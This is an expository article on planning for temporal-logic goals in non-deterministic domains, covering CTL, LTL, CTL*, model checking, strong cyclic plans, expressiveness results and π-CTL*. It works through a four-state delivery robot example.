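# Planning for CTL* goals by model checking, and formal goals for autonomous agents

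## Plans, uncertain outcomes and temporal logic

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance which actions will bring about a desired result. A planner is a program that takes a description of an environment and the actions available there, a starting situation and a goal, and returns a plan. In the classical form of the problem, the goal is to reach any one of a set of final states. Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, call this a reachability goal.

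Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about how things change over time, such as "the door is eventually locked" or "the pump never runs dry". Computer scientists began using it in the late 1970s to verify programs. About twenty years later, planning researchers began to write goals in it, because a temporal formula can describe the whole execution of a plan and not just its final state. Such goals are called extended goals. The most widely used temporal logics in this field are LTL, CTL, and CTL*, which contains the other two.

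### What a final state leaves out

Suppose a robot's owner wants it to keep fetching goods from a storeroom. No set of final states expresses this goal. If the owner names the storeroom as the final state, the robot can drive there once and halt. If she names the loading dock, it can halt after one round trip.

Suppose she also wants the robot always to be able to get back. A complete record of where the robot went is then not enough to judge it. A reckless robot may try a shortcut that could have trapped it permanently, get through by luck, and reach the storeroom after passing through exactly the same places as a cautious one. The two robots differ in what could have happened, on a branch of possible events that did not occur.

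That difference exists only because actions can have more than one outcome. Pistore and Traverso (2001) point out in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains* that a plan may therefore have many different executions, and that a goal can impose some requirements on all of them and others on only some.

### The delivery example

A planning domain consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the possible next states for each action. An action is non-deterministic if it has several possible next states, and the agent can't choose which one results. Pistore and Vardi give the example of a robot that tries to pick up an object and may let it slip. They also require every state to have at least one available action so that an execution can always continue, with the agent waiting if it has nothing left to do.

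A domain with four states is enough to show most of what matters about extended goals.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | leave | Hall |
| Hall | rush | Store or Stuck |
| Hall | creep | Store or Hall |
| Hall | idle | Hall |
| Hall | return | Dock |
| Store | stay | Store |
| Store | exit | Hall |
| Stuck | stay | Stuck |

The robot starts in Dock. Rushing through the Hall either gets it to the Store at once or leaves it permanently stuck. Creeping either gets it to the Store or leaves it in the Hall, where it can try again. The table gives no probabilities, so the domain specifies that creep may fail but not how often. After every action the robot can see which state it is in, an assumption that planning researchers call full observability.

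A plan, or policy, is a rule that picks the next action from the current state and, where needed, a finite memory. "Leave, rush, stay" is a plan without memory: leave when in Dock, rush when in Hall, and stay when in Store or Stuck. Pistore and Vardi use a more general definition, in which the action may depend on the entire history. In their blocks-world example, the goal is to build a tower of three blocks and then take it down, and the plan prescribes two different actions for the same arrangement of blocks, depending on what came before. The delivery robot's simplest goals don't require a plan that depends on history.

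Once the plan is fixed, the only open choices are those of the environment. Strike out every action that the plan does not use, keep the states that the robot can still get to, and the remainder is a graph. For "leave, rush, stay" the arrows run from Dock to Hall, from Hall to Store and to Stuck, and from Store and Stuck back to themselves. This is the plan's execution structure. (For a plan with memory, each node also has to record the current value of the memory.)

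Logicians call a graph like this a Kripke structure. *Planning for CTL\*-Specified Temporally Extended Goals via Model Checking* (Akintunde, 2017) uses a version with four parts: a finite set W of states, a set W₀ of initial states, a transition relation T that gives every state at least one successor, and a labelling L that assigns to each state the atomic propositions true there. The delivery example has four propositions, dock, hall, store and stuck, each true only in the state of the same name. A path is an infinite sequence of states w₀, w₁, w₂, … in which T links each state to the next.

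"Leave, rush, stay" has only two paths from Dock: Dock, Hall, Store, Store, ... and Dock, Hall, Stuck, Stuck, ..., with the last state repeating forever. If creep replaces rush, there are infinitely many paths. The robot may spend any number of steps in the Hall, from one upwards, before it reaches the Store, and on one further path it stays in the Hall forever because creep never works.

### The syntax and meaning of CTL*

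CTL* has two kinds of formula, and most confusion about the logic comes from mixing them up. A state formula is true or false at a state. A path formula is true or false on a path. With q for any atomic proposition, the grammar that Pistore and Vardi give is:

```
state formulas   ψ ::= q | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | A φ | E φ
path formulas    φ ::= ψ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ
```

The path quantifiers A ("on all executions from here") and E ("on some execution from here") turn a path formula into a state formula. The temporal operators X ("next") and U ("until") build path formulas. A complete CTL* formula is a state formula, so a goal can always be evaluated at the initial state.

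For the exact meaning, let π be the path w₀, w₁, w₂, … and let πᵢ be the part of it that starts at wᵢ. Then:

- q holds at a state if q is among that state's labels, and ¬ and ∧ have their usual meaning.
- A φ holds at a state if φ holds on every path that starts there; E φ holds if φ holds on at least one.
- A state formula holds on π if it holds at w₀.
- X φ holds on π if φ holds on π₁.
- φ₁ U φ₂ holds on π if there is some j ≥ 0 such that φ₂ holds on πⱼ and φ₁ holds on πₖ for every k from 0 up to j − 1.

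Three more operators are abbreviations. F φ, "eventually", is short for true U φ. G φ, "always", is short for ¬F¬φ. φ₁ W φ₂, "weak until", is short for (φ₁ U φ₂) ∨ G φ₁. It means that φ₁ holds until φ₂ does, or forever if φ₂ never does.

The order of the operators G and F greatly changes a formula's meaning. GF q means that at every point on the path, q is true then or later, so q is true infinitely often. FG q means that from some point on, q is always true. Pistore and Vardi illustrate the difference with a tower of blocks on a table that something may bump while the robot waits. An execution in which the tower keeps falling and the robot keeps rebuilding it satisfies GF tower but violates FG tower.

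The owner's two requests can now be written as formulas. "Keep delivering" becomes AGF store, which means that on every execution the robot is in the Store infinitely often. "Never lose the way back" becomes AG EF dock. EF dock is true in a state if some path from that state leads to Dock, and AG requires this at every state on every path. These are paths in the plan's own execution structure, so a way back counts only if the plan might take it. A record of the robot's movements is not enough to check AG EF dock, because the formula also depends on paths that the robot could have taken but didn't. Any plan that at some point rushes violates the formula, because rushing may land the robot in Stuck, which it can't leave. A plan that shuttles between Dock and Hall satisfies the formula but never delivers anything.

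Restricting the grammar of CTL* gives the two older logics, LTL and CTL. LTL (linear temporal logic) allows no quantifiers inside the formula. An LTL formula describes single executions and is true of a structure if it holds on all paths from the initial state, so it has an implicit A in front. AGF store is thus the LTL formula GF store with the A written out. CTL (computation tree logic) keeps the quantifiers but requires each X, F, G, U or W to stand directly under its own A or E. AGF store is not a CTL formula, because its F has no quantifier of its own, but it is equivalent to the CTL formula AG AF store. Such a translation does not always exist. The CTL formula AG EF dock has no equivalent in LTL, and the LTL formula FG store has none in CTL.

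### What a model checker does

A model checker is a program that decides whether a formula is true at the initial states of a Kripke structure. For CTL, it usually computes the set of states where each subformula holds, starting with the innermost subformulas.

To evaluate EF store over the whole delivery domain with all its actions, the checker starts with the set {Store} and repeatedly adds every state that has an arrow into the set. The first round adds Hall, since both rush and creep may lead from there to Store. The second adds Dock, and the third adds nothing, so the final set is {Dock, Hall, Store}. The formula is true because this set contains the initial state. The checker never adds Stuck, because its only arrow leads back to itself. Many model checkers also produce evidence, which is a counterexample for a false universal formula and a witness for a true existential one. A witness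 is an execution that makes the formula true, such as Dock, Hall, Store for EF store.

Four states are easy to list, but a domain with thirty independent yes-or-no facts has over a billion. Symbolic model checkers avoid listing states one by one. They encode each state as a string of bits and represent a set of states as a Boolean function that returns 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others. They store this function as a binary decision diagram (BDD).

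Akintunde explains the idea with the function x₁ ∧ x₂. Its full decision tree tests x₁, then x₂ on both branches, so it has three tests and four leaves. If x₁ is 0, the answer is 0 whatever x₂ is, so the test of x₂ on that branch is redundant. Leaves with the same value can also merge, so two tests and two leaves remain. If the four delivery states have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, with Stuck as 11, this diagram is the BDD for the set {Stuck}.

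With the order of the variables fixed, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced binary decision diagram (BDD). A model checker can therefore tell whether another backward round has added any states by comparing two diagrams. BDDs don't always reduce the space needed, because some functions still require a diagram of exponential size. The reduction was large enough in practice for Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues (2001), in *MBP*, to build a planner on BDDs. They present BDDs as a practical way to handle the size of realistic planning problems, especially in non-deterministic domains.

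### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Let p be a condition the agent should bring about. Planning researchers distinguish three grades of plan for reaching p, and each corresponds to a CTL formula that the plan's execution structure must satisfy.

| Grade | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | EF p | some execution reaches p |
| Strong cyclic | A(EF p W p) | p remains reachable for as long as the agent has not reached it |
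| Strong | AF p | every execution reaches p |

Every strong plan is strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic plan is weak.

With p = store, "leave, rush, stay" is only a weak plan. One of its two paths reaches the Store, so EF store is true. On the other path, the robot enters Stuck before reaching the Store and can no longer get there, so A(EF store W store) is false.

The plan "Leave, creep until in the Store, stay" is strong cyclic because, at every point in its execution, the robot either has already crept successfully or still can. The plan is not strong, since on one path creep fails forever and the robot never leaves the Hall. The formula uses the weak until, W, to allow that path. With U instead of W, it would require every execution to reach p eventually, which is equivalent to AF p.

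No strong plan exists for this goal. The only ways into the Store are rush and creep. If the plan ever rushes, the robot may end in Stuck. If it creeps, the robot may stay in the Hall, and this may happen every time. Idling and returning to Dock only postpone the choice. Giving the plan memory doesn't help, because whatever action it prescribes next, some outcome keeps the robot out of the Store. AGF store, the formula for "keep delivering", has no strong plan either, because a robot that may never reach the Store cannot be certain to reach it repeatedly.

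Pistore and Vardi use a game to explain why there are three grades of plan. A hostile player, who wants the goal to fail, and a friendly player, who wants it to succeed, take turns choosing how the agent's actions turn out, each for a finite stretch. If the hostile player makes every choice, the agent needs a strong plan. If the friendly player makes every choice, a weak plan is enough. If the hostile player goes first and must then leave all later choices to the friendly player, the agent needs a strong cyclic plan. They prove that for reachability goals every other order of turns, however long, is equivalent to one of these three.

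A strong cyclic plan can in principle loop forever, so its value depends on the assumption that retries do not fail forever. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, observed that the planning literature had mostly left this assumption informal, and that it is wrong to formalize it in the obvious way, by assuming that any action performed infinitely often shows each of its outcomes infinitely often. In their counterexample, an agent wants two coins on the table, both showing heads. It picks up both coins, flips one, flips the other, and starts over if it has not succeeded. If the coins land heads and tails in one round, tails and heads in the next, and keep alternating, each coin comes up heads infinitely often and tails infinitely often, but the agent never gets two heads.

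D'Ippolito and colleagues correct the assumption by attaching it to states, so that an action performed infinitely often in the same state must produce each of its outcomes infinitely often in that state. The alternating coins violate this because the second coin always lands tails when the first shows heads. Under the corrected assumption, they prove that a plan prescribing a single action in each state is strong cyclic if and only if it reaches the goal on every execution that is fair in this sense.

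Probabilities make the fairness assumption easier to judge. If each creep independently had a one in ten chance of working, the chance of fifty failures in a row would be about half of one per cent, and would approach zero with more attempts. But this calculation depends on independence. If creep fails because a crate is blocking the storeroom door, the next attempt will fail too, and a robot with a correct strong cyclic plan will keep creeping until its battery is flat. Checking the plan cannot establish fairness, because fairness is a claim about the environment.

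The literature also contains a different formula for strong cyclic plans, AG EF p, which Akintunde uses. The two formulas agree on any plan that stays in a goal state once it gets there, and "leave, creep until in the Store, stay" satisfies both. They can differ when the plan leaves the goal state. Suppose the goal is to reach the Hall and the plan is "leave, rush, stay". The robot is in the Hall after one step whatever happens, so the plan is strong for this goal. It then goes on to Store or Stuck and never returns, so AG EF hall is false. Defining strong cyclic plans by AG EF p would therefore make this plan strong but not strong cyclic, although every strong plan should also be strong cyclic.

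*Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Daniele, Traverso and Vardi, 1999) gave the first formal account of strong cyclic plans in temporal logic. D'Ippolito and colleagues attribute the AG EF formula to that paper and the weak until formula to Pistore and Traverso, who two years later dropped the part of the condition that concerns what happens after success. The AG EF formula fits the informal description still given in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003), in which an execution can always terminate and has achieved the goal when it does. If reaching the goal ends the execution, the two formulas agree. For a robot that is supposed to carry on working, AG EF p is strictly stronger and is often what its owner wants, as in the requirement that the robot never lose the way back.

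### Where the logics came from

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL for program verification in 1977. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced CTL and model checking for it in 1981. They used CTL to construct systems as well as check them, deriving the synchronisation parts of concurrent programs from a specification. LTL and CTL had developed separately, and it was not obvious how to compare a logic of single executions with a logic of branching ones. Emerson and Joseph Halpern defined CTL* in 1983 as a common language for comparing them.

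Researchers began using these tools for planning in the late 1990s, largely through a group in Trento, Italy. In *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998) gave a procedure that finds a strong plan whenever one exists, and implemented it in the planner MBP. Work on strong cyclic plans followed in 1999. This research still dealt with reachability goals, and used temporal logic to define when a plan achieves one. In 2001, Pistore and Traverso allowed the goals themselves to be written in CTL. Akintunde's 2017 project at Imperial College London aimed to do the same with full CTL*.

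## What LTL, CTL and CTL* can each say

Planning for a CTL* goal can take far more computation than planning for a CTL goal, so CTL* is worth using only if some goals need it. Showing that a goal needs CTL* requires proving that no LTL or CTL formula is equivalent to it. Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same truth value at the initial state of every Kripke structure. Testing candidate formulas one by one can't prove this, because each logic has infinitely many. Logicians instead look for two structures, only one of which satisfies the goal, that satisfy the same formulas of the smaller logic, or at least the same formulas up to a given length.

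### LTL and the way back

An LTL formula must hold on every path from the initial state, so deleting paths can never make it false. *Model-Checking* (Kfoury, 2018) recommends using this fact to prove that formulas are not equivalent. Deleting a path can make a CTL formula false, because the formula may require that such a path exists.

Two plans for the delivery robot show that LTL can't express AG EF store. "Leave, creep until in the Store, stay" satisfies this goal. "Leave, idle" violates it, because its only execution is Dock, Hall, Hall, and so on forever. This is also one possible execution of the creeping plan, which occurs if creep fails every time. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF store. Then φ would hold on every execution of the creeping plan, including the one it shares with the idling plan. Since the idling plan has no other execution, it would satisfy φ and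 therefore AG EF store, which contradicts the fact that it violates this goal.

Emerson and Halpern, in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (1986), use the same kind of argument to show that LTL can't express even EF p. They take a two-state structure and delete the arrow that leads to p. EF p on its own can still be checked using LTL, because the formula G ¬p fails exactly when some path reaches p. This workaround doesn't extend to AG EF p, which requires p to be reachable from every state along every path. Many ordinary requirements have this form. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives the example that recovery should be possible from any fault, which in CTL is AG(fault → EF working).

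Two structures can produce the same sequences of labels and still differ in which options remain open at a given point. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, uses a textbook example with two vending machines. After the customer pays, the first machine can deliver either soda or beer. The second has two buttons and blocks one at random as soon as it has the coin. Both produce the same sequences of payments, sodas and beers, so every LTL formula about those three things has the same truth value for both. The CTL formula AG(pay → AX(EX soda ∧ EX beer)) is true only of the first machine.

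### CTL and settling down

The LTL goal A FG hall means that on every execution the robot eventually stays in the Hall forever. CTL requires a quantifier in front of the G as well. Using A there gives AF AG hall, which is stronger because it requires every execution to reach a point after which the robot cannot leave the Hall.

Randour's *Computation tree logic* distinguishes FG p from AF AG p with a three-state example. In the first state p is true, and the system can stay there or move to the second, where p is false. From the second it must move to the third, where p is true forever. Every path satisfies FG p, because it either stays in the first state forever or ends in the third. But AF AG p fails, because on the path that stays in the first state, the system can always move to the second, so AG p is never true. The delivery robot behaves this way if it creeps until it gets into the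 Store, exits, and then idles in the Hall forever. If creep never works, the robot stays in the Hall forever, but at every moment it could still enter the Store.

This rules out only one candidate, but Emerson and Halpern rule out all of them by proving that CTL can't express E GF p. Since A FG hall is the negation of E GF ¬hall, and the negation of a CTL formula is also a CTL formula, CTL can't express A FG hall either.

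For every number n they build two structures, which are easier to picture with a robot, where p means "outside the Hall". In the first structure the robot has n vouchers. Being outside uses up one voucher, and between trips the robot may wait in the Hall for any length of time. When the vouchers run out it has to stay in the Hall, so no path visits the outside infinitely often and E GF p is false. The second structure is the same except that the robot may reuse its first voucher without limit. Some path therefore visits the outside infinitely often, and E GF p is true.

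Induction on formula length shows that short CTL formulas have the same truth values on the two structures. For a robot in a given place, a formula of length k has the same truth value whether the robot has k vouchers left or more. This is because the, value of a CTL formula at a state depends on the values of shorter formulas at that state and the states after it, so adding an operator can make at most one more voucher matter. Reusing the first voucher therefore makes no difference to a formula of length n or less, since spending a voucher would take the robot to a state where all the shorter subformulas have the same values. If E GF p had a CTL equivalent of some length n, that equivalent would be true of one of the two structures for n and false of the other, which contradicts this result.

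CTL cannot nest temporal operators under a single quantifier. Emerson and Halpern cite an earlier result that formulas which only combine temporal operators with Boolean connectives under a quantifier always have CTL equivalents. For example, E(F p ∧ F q) is equivalent to EF(p ∧ EF q) ∨ EF(q ∧ EF p), because a path that reaches both p and q must reach one of them no later than the other. Nested operators can express goals that CTL cannot, even when the goal concerns only a finite stretch of time. Suppose the robot must at some point spend two consecutive steps at the Dock so that someone can load it. The goal is A F(dock ∧ X dock), and Emerson and Halpern prove that no CTL formula is equivalent to it.

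### Which quantifiers can be added safely

Adding a quantifier in front of the second operator changes the meaning of two of the four combinations of F and G. Readers and writers of temporal formulas often assume that it changes all of them or none.

| CTL* formula | With a second quantifier | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| A GF p | AG AF p | yes |
| E FG p | EF EG p | yes |
| A FG p | AF AG p | no |
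| E GF p | EG EF p | no |

A GF p and AG AF p are equivalent. Suppose every path from the initial state visits p infinitely often. Any path from a reachable state can be turned into a path from the initial state by adding the steps that led to that state. The combined path visits p infinitely often, so the part from the reachable state onward visits p at least once, and AF p holds at that state. Conversely, if AF p holds at every reachable state, then p always lies ahead on every path, so every path visits it infinitely often. Negating both formulas and replacing ¬p with p shows that E FG p is equivalent to EF EG p. E FG p can therefore be expressed in CTL, although E GF p cannot.

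RWTH Aachen's *CTL, LTL and CTL∗ Model checking* presents Clarke and Draghicescu's simple test for whether a CTL formula can be translated into LTL. The test deletes all the path quantifiers from the CTL formula. If the resulting LTL formula is not equivalent to the original, no LTL formula is. Deleting the quantifiers from AF AG p gives FG p, and Randour's three states show that the two are not equivalent. AF AG p therefore cannot be expressed in LTL, just as A FG p cannot be expressed in CTL.

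Some CTL* formulas that break CTL's syntax rules still have CTL equivalents. AG E(GF store ∧ GF dock) means that it always remains possible to go back and forth between Store and Dock forever. It is equivalent to the CTL formula AG EF store ∧ AG EF dock, because if both places are reachable from every state that can arise, one can build the required path by going to the Store, then to the Dock, then back to the Store, and so on forever.

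### The shuttle goal

The owner's original request, "keep delivering", has no strong plan, because creep may fail forever. She can make an exception for that case and still insist on everything else. The result is the shuttle goal:

```
A(FG hall ∨ (GF store ∧ GF dock)) ∧ AG EF store
```

Its first half means that on every execution the robot either eventually stays in the Hall forever or visits both the Store and the Dock infinitely often. Its second half means that the Store always remains reachable.

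The plan "leave, idle" satisfies the first half of the goal, but the second half rules it out. If the robot stays in the Hall forever and creeps only a finite number of times, then after the last creep it idles, and its only possible future never reaches the Store. So under the full goal, the robot can stay in the Hall forever only if it keeps creeping and creep keeps failing. The second half is not enough by itself either, because "leave, creep until in the Store, stay" satisfies it without bringing anything back. Any plan in which the robot might rush fails both halves, because the robot may get stuck.

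A plan that does satisfy the goal is to leave the Dock, creep until in the Store, exit, return to the Dock and start again. In the Hall, the robot has to creep on the way out and return on the way back, so the plan needs one bit of memory.

The shuttle goal is a conjunction of an LTL formula that CTL can't express and a CTL formula that LTL can't express. That alone doesn't prove that the whole goal lies outside both logics, so the goal needs its own proof. For instance, AG EF p is not in LTL, but AG EF p ∧ A GF p is, because A GF p implies AG EF p and the conjunction reduces to A GF p.

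This goal cannot be expressed in LTL. The shuttle plan satisfies it, and in one execution of that plan creep fails every time, giving Dock, Hall, Hall, Hall, and so on. If all the other executions are removed, the one left is the only execution of the plan "leave, idle". That plan satisfies FG hall but violates AG EF store. Removing executions has therefore made the goal false, which cannot happen with an LTL formula.

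The goal cannot be expressed in CTL either. An equivalent CTL formula would have to agree with the goal on every structure, however the states are labelled, including structures where store is true everywhere and dock nowhere. Substituting true for store and false for dock makes GF dock false, which eliminates the disjunct containing it, and makes AG EF store true, so the goal reduces to A FG hall. The same substitution in the equivalent CTL formula would produce a CTL formula for A FG hall, and Emerson and Halpern proved that none exists.

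ECTL, which adds an "infinitely often" operator to CTL, can express E GF p and therefore A FG p. But replacing only store with true turns the shuttle goal into A(FG hall ∨ GF dock), whose negation is E(GF ¬hall ∧ FG ¬dock). *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that no ECTL formula is equivalent to E(GF p ∧ FG q), so ECTL cannot express the shuttle goal either.

Most common planning goals don't need anything so large.

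| Goal | Formula | Smallest logic |
|---|---|---|
| Reach p | AF p | LTL or CTL |
| Maintain p | AG p | LTL or CTL |
| Avoid p | AG ¬p | LTL or CTL |
| Respond to every request | AG(request → AF response) | LTL or CTL |
| Visit p forever | A GF p | LTL or CTL |
| Reach p, then maintain it | A FG p | LTL |
| Hold p for two steps in a row at some point | A F(p ∧ X p) | LTL |
| Keep a return to p possible | AG EF p | CTL |
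| Reach p, retrying as often as necessary | A(EF p W p) | CTL |
| Shuttle goal | A(FG hall ∨ (GF store ∧ GF dock)) ∧ AG EF store | CTL* |

"Reach p, then maintain it" is ambiguous. If the owner wants a moment after which p can no longer fail, the goal is AF AG p, and CTL is the smallest logic that can express it.

### The dispute over linear and branching time

Computer scientists have argued about these differences since 1980, when Leslie Lamport published *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*. He later recalled that the subject came up around 1978 in a Stanford seminar on Pnueli's logic, where people became very confused about "always" and "eventually". On a single execution, "p eventually happens" and "p is not always false" mean the same thing. With branching, "eventually" can mean that p is inevitable (AF p), while "not always false" means that p is possible (EF p). Lamport concluded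 that linear time is the better basis for reasoning about concurrent programs, partly because his branching logic couldn't express fair scheduling, the requirement that a process that is infinitely often ready to run eventually runs.

Emerson and Halpern replied that Lamport had compared two particular logics and drawn a conclusion about linear and branching logics in general. CTL*, which is also a branching logic, can express fair scheduling and every other LTL property. They agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because the verifier usually wants to know that all the program's executions are correct.

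Moshe Vardi, who co-wrote *The Planning Spectrum*, made a broader case against branching time in 2001. He argued that CTL is unintuitive, hard to use, unsuited to compositional reasoning (proving things about the parts of a system and combining the results), and incompatible with methods that mix formal proof with simulation. He attributed all of these faults to branching time itself, so they would count against CTL* too.

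The difference between A FG p and AF AG p makes the first complaint easy to believe. The complaint about composition rests on the same fact that keeps LTL from expressing AG EF store. Suppose a second robot shares the corridor and its only effect is to prevent some of the first robot's executions. Any LTL formula that was true of the first robot alone stays true, but AG EF store may become false, because the second robot might park in front of the storeroom door. In simulation, a log of one execution can refute AG ¬stuck, but no log can refute AG EF store, because a log doesn't record what else the robot could have done.

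Industry largely sided with Vardi in favoring linear time. In *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, his slides for a 2025 conference, Vardi recounts that hardware companies began work on a standard specification language in 2000 and debated linear and branching time fiercely. The result, PSL, is LTL with regular expressions and some hardware features, plus a branching-time extension that he describes as an acknowledgement of IBM's earlier language. He also quotes a 2009 email in which Clarke, one of the inventors of CTL, wrote that he no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching-time logic. Vardi was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on Intel's competing linear language. The standard is also meant for verifying hardware designs that engineers have already written.

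The case for branching time is strongest when a program has to produce the design itself, as a planner does. Emerson and Halpern give the example of a process that serves a terminal. The process must be able to wait forever for a keystroke that never comes, and also to receive one and act on it. The natural LTL formula says that on every execution the process either waits forever or eventually acts. A synthesis program can satisfy this with a process that always acts and has no option to wait. "Leave, idle" is the same kind of degenerate solution to the first half of the shuttle goal. A human engineer would be unlikely to propose it, but a search algorithm may return it as readily as a more useful plan if both satisfy the formula.

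A defender of linear time can answer that the owner should state her assumptions about the environment and then demand the result outright. Suppose the labels also record the robot's next action, so that creep is a proposition. She could then use the LTL goal (GF creep → GF store) → (GF store ∧ GF dock). The assumption is that if the robot creeps infinitely often, it enters the Store infinitely often. Under that assumption, the robot must visit both the Store and the Dock infinitely often. The shuttle plan satisfies this goal and "leave, idle" violates it. This is consistent with the proof that the shuttle goal is not in LTL, because labels that include actions distinguish idling forever from creeping forever without success.

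The two goals are still not equivalent, because the LTL goal also accepts a plan the shuttle goal rejects, one that returns to the Dock after every failed creep. More importantly, to use the LTL goal, the owner must know which actions can fail and what to assume about each. The owner doesn't need to know this to use AG EF store, but that goal guarantees only that the Store stays reachable.

Pistore and Vardi accept that planning needs grades between "on all executions" and "on some execution", but they object to the way CTL and CTL* interleave quantifiers with temporal operators. This interleaving makes it hard to extend the formula for strong cyclic plans from reaching a state to arbitrary temporal goals. They propose a language that leaves the LTL formula intact and puts all the quantifiers in front of it.

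## What the quantifiers in a goal range over

The path quantifiers A and E range over executions, so a goal is ambiguous until its author says which executions count. A domain allows many executions that a given plan rules out, because the robot could take actions that the plan never uses. So far, A and E have ranged over the plan's executions. Pistore and Traverso adopted this convention when they brought CTL goals into planning, and they defined plans so that it works even when the robot needs memory.

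### Plans with contexts

In their definition a plan has four parts:

- a finite set of contexts, which are the possible values of the plan's memory;
- an initial context c₀;
- an action function act(s, c), which gives the action to take in state s and context c;
- a context function ctxt(s, c, s′), which gives the new context once that action has led from s to s′.

The context function takes the new state s′ as an input because the robot learns the outcome of an action only after acting. A plan can therefore use the context to record whether a creep worked. Neither function needs to be defined for combinations of state and context that cannot arise.

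The nodes of the plan's execution structure are pairs (s, c) of a state and a context. An arrow runs from (s, c) to (s′, c′) if act(s, c) can lead from s to s′ and c′ is ctxt(s, c, s′). The structure contains only pairs reachable from the initial state and c₀. Each pair carries the labels of its state, so a goal can mention the Hall but not the plan's context. The plan satisfies the goal if the goal formula is true at the initial pair. A plan with a single context gives the same graph as removing the unused actions.

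### Why the robot needs two contexts

Suppose the owner wants both the Store and the Dock to remain reachable forever, which is the goal AG EF store ∧ AG EF dock. The robot has only one possible action in the Dock, so a plan without memory differs from other such plans in what it does in the Hall and in the Store. There are four possibilities for the Hall:

- If the plan idles there, the robot never gets to the Store.
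- If it returns, the robot goes back and forth between Dock and Hall and never gets to the Store either.
- If it rushes, the robot may end in Stuck, from which it can reach neither place.
- If it creeps, the Store stays reachable, but the robot never sees the Dock again. Whether it stays in the Store or exits makes no difference, because exiting leads back to the Hall, where it creeps again.

Every plan that always does the same thing in the Hall therefore fails. A plan with two contexts, "towards Store" and "towards Dock", can succeed. It starts in "towards Store".

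| State | Context | Action | Next state and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | towards Store | leave | Hall, towards Store |
| Hall | towards Store | creep | Store, towards Dock; or Hall, towards Store |
| Store | towards Dock | exit | Hall, towards Dock |
| Hall | towards Dock | return | Dock, towards Store |

The execution structure has four nodes, one for each row. Working backwards from the Store node adds the creeping Hall node, then the Dock node, then the returning Hall node, so AG EF store holds. Working backwards from the Dock node adds the returning Hall node, then the Store node, then the creeping Hall node, so AG EF dock also holds.

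This is the shuttle plan from the previous section written out in full, and its structure makes the rest of the shuttle goal easy to check. The only loop that avoids the Dock and the Store is the arrow from the creeping Hall node to itself. An execution either takes that arrow forever from some point on, which satisfies FG hall, or keeps going around the large loop, which satisfies GF store ∧ GF dock.

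### Two readings of "return stays possible"

The plan "leave, creep until in the Store, stay" violates AG EF dock. Once the robot is in the Store, the plan keeps it there, so no path in the execution structure leads back to the Dock, even though the domain still offers exit and return. "Return stays possible" may mean either that the plan might bring the robot back or that the robot could still go back if it abandoned the plan.

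People often mean the second. Zhao's *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents* (2010) gives the example of a driver who wants a gas station within four miles at every point of a trip. She wants the stations to be there in case she needs to change her route. She isn't asking for a route that passes through all of them, or even one that might include a visit to one.

One way to get this reading is to evaluate the whole formula on the domain, with all its actions, but then the formula can't be used to judge a plan. AF store is false in the delivery domain, whatever the plan, because the robot could idle. Evaluating a goal on the domain also hides whether the agent or the environment makes each choice. Suppose a state has two arrows, one to a safe place and one to a broken machine. They may be two outcomes of one action, in which case the environment determines which one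 occurs, or two actions with one outcome each, in which case the agent chooses. The graph is the same in both cases, so every CTL* formula has the same truth value. Zhao uses a pair of domains like this to prove that CTL*, evaluated on the domain, cannot express some goals. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals based on alpha-CTL* (Menezes and Pereira, 2025) addresses the problem with α-CTL, a logic that branches on actions.

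### π-CTL*: separate quantifiers for plan and domain

In 2004 two researchers at Arizona State University proposed to have both kinds of quantifier in one language. Baral and Zhao, in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, kept A and E for the executions of the domain and added Aπ and Eπ for those of the plan. Here π stands for the policy and not, as in the earlier definition of CTL*, for a path. Path formulas have the same grammar as in CTL*, and the state formulas of π-CTL* are:

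```
ψ ::= q | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | A φ | E φ | Aπ φ | Eπ φ
```

The meaning of a formula depends on two transition relations over the same states:

- R(s, s′) holds if at least one action available in s has s′ as a possible next state.
- Rπ(s, s′) holds if the action that the policy prescribes in s has s′ as a possible next state.

A φ and E φ quantify over the paths in R that start at the current state. Aπ φ and Eπ φ quantify over the paths in Rπ. Everything else works as in CTL*. A policy satisfies a goal if the formula is true at the initial state.

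Baral and Zhao's policies map states to actions and have no memory. For a plan with contexts, Aπ and Eπ can range over the paths of its execution structure, while domain quantifiers cover every action available in the current state, regardless of context. These readings are enough for the formulas below because none of them has a policy quantifier inside a domain quantifier.

The two readings of "return stays possible" are now different formulas:

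- AπG EπF dock: wherever the plan may lead, the plan might still bring the robot back to the Dock.
- AπG EF dock: wherever the plan may lead, the domain still contains a route to the Dock.

The first implies the second because every path of the plan is also a path of the domain. Comparing five plans shows how much the two differ.

| Plan | AπG EπF dock | AπG EF dock | AπG EπF store | AπG EF store |
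|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, rush, stay | no | no | no | no |
| Leave, idle | no | yes | no | yes |
| Leave, return, repeat | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Leave, creep until in the Store, stay | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two-context plan | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In this domain, a plan satisfies the domain reading, for either place, if and only if it never rushes. This reading is far too weak for deliveries, since "leave, idle" keeps them possible but never makes one. It may be right for the way back, though. An owner who wants the robot to carry one load to the Store and wait there for further orders can use the goal Aπ(EπF store W store) ∧ AπG EF dock, which "leave, creep until in the Store, stay" satisfies. If the second half used EπF dock instead, the plan would have to include some chance of driving back without being told to. The same choice between EF and EπF comes up when the state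 to keep within reach is one where a person can switch the robot off.

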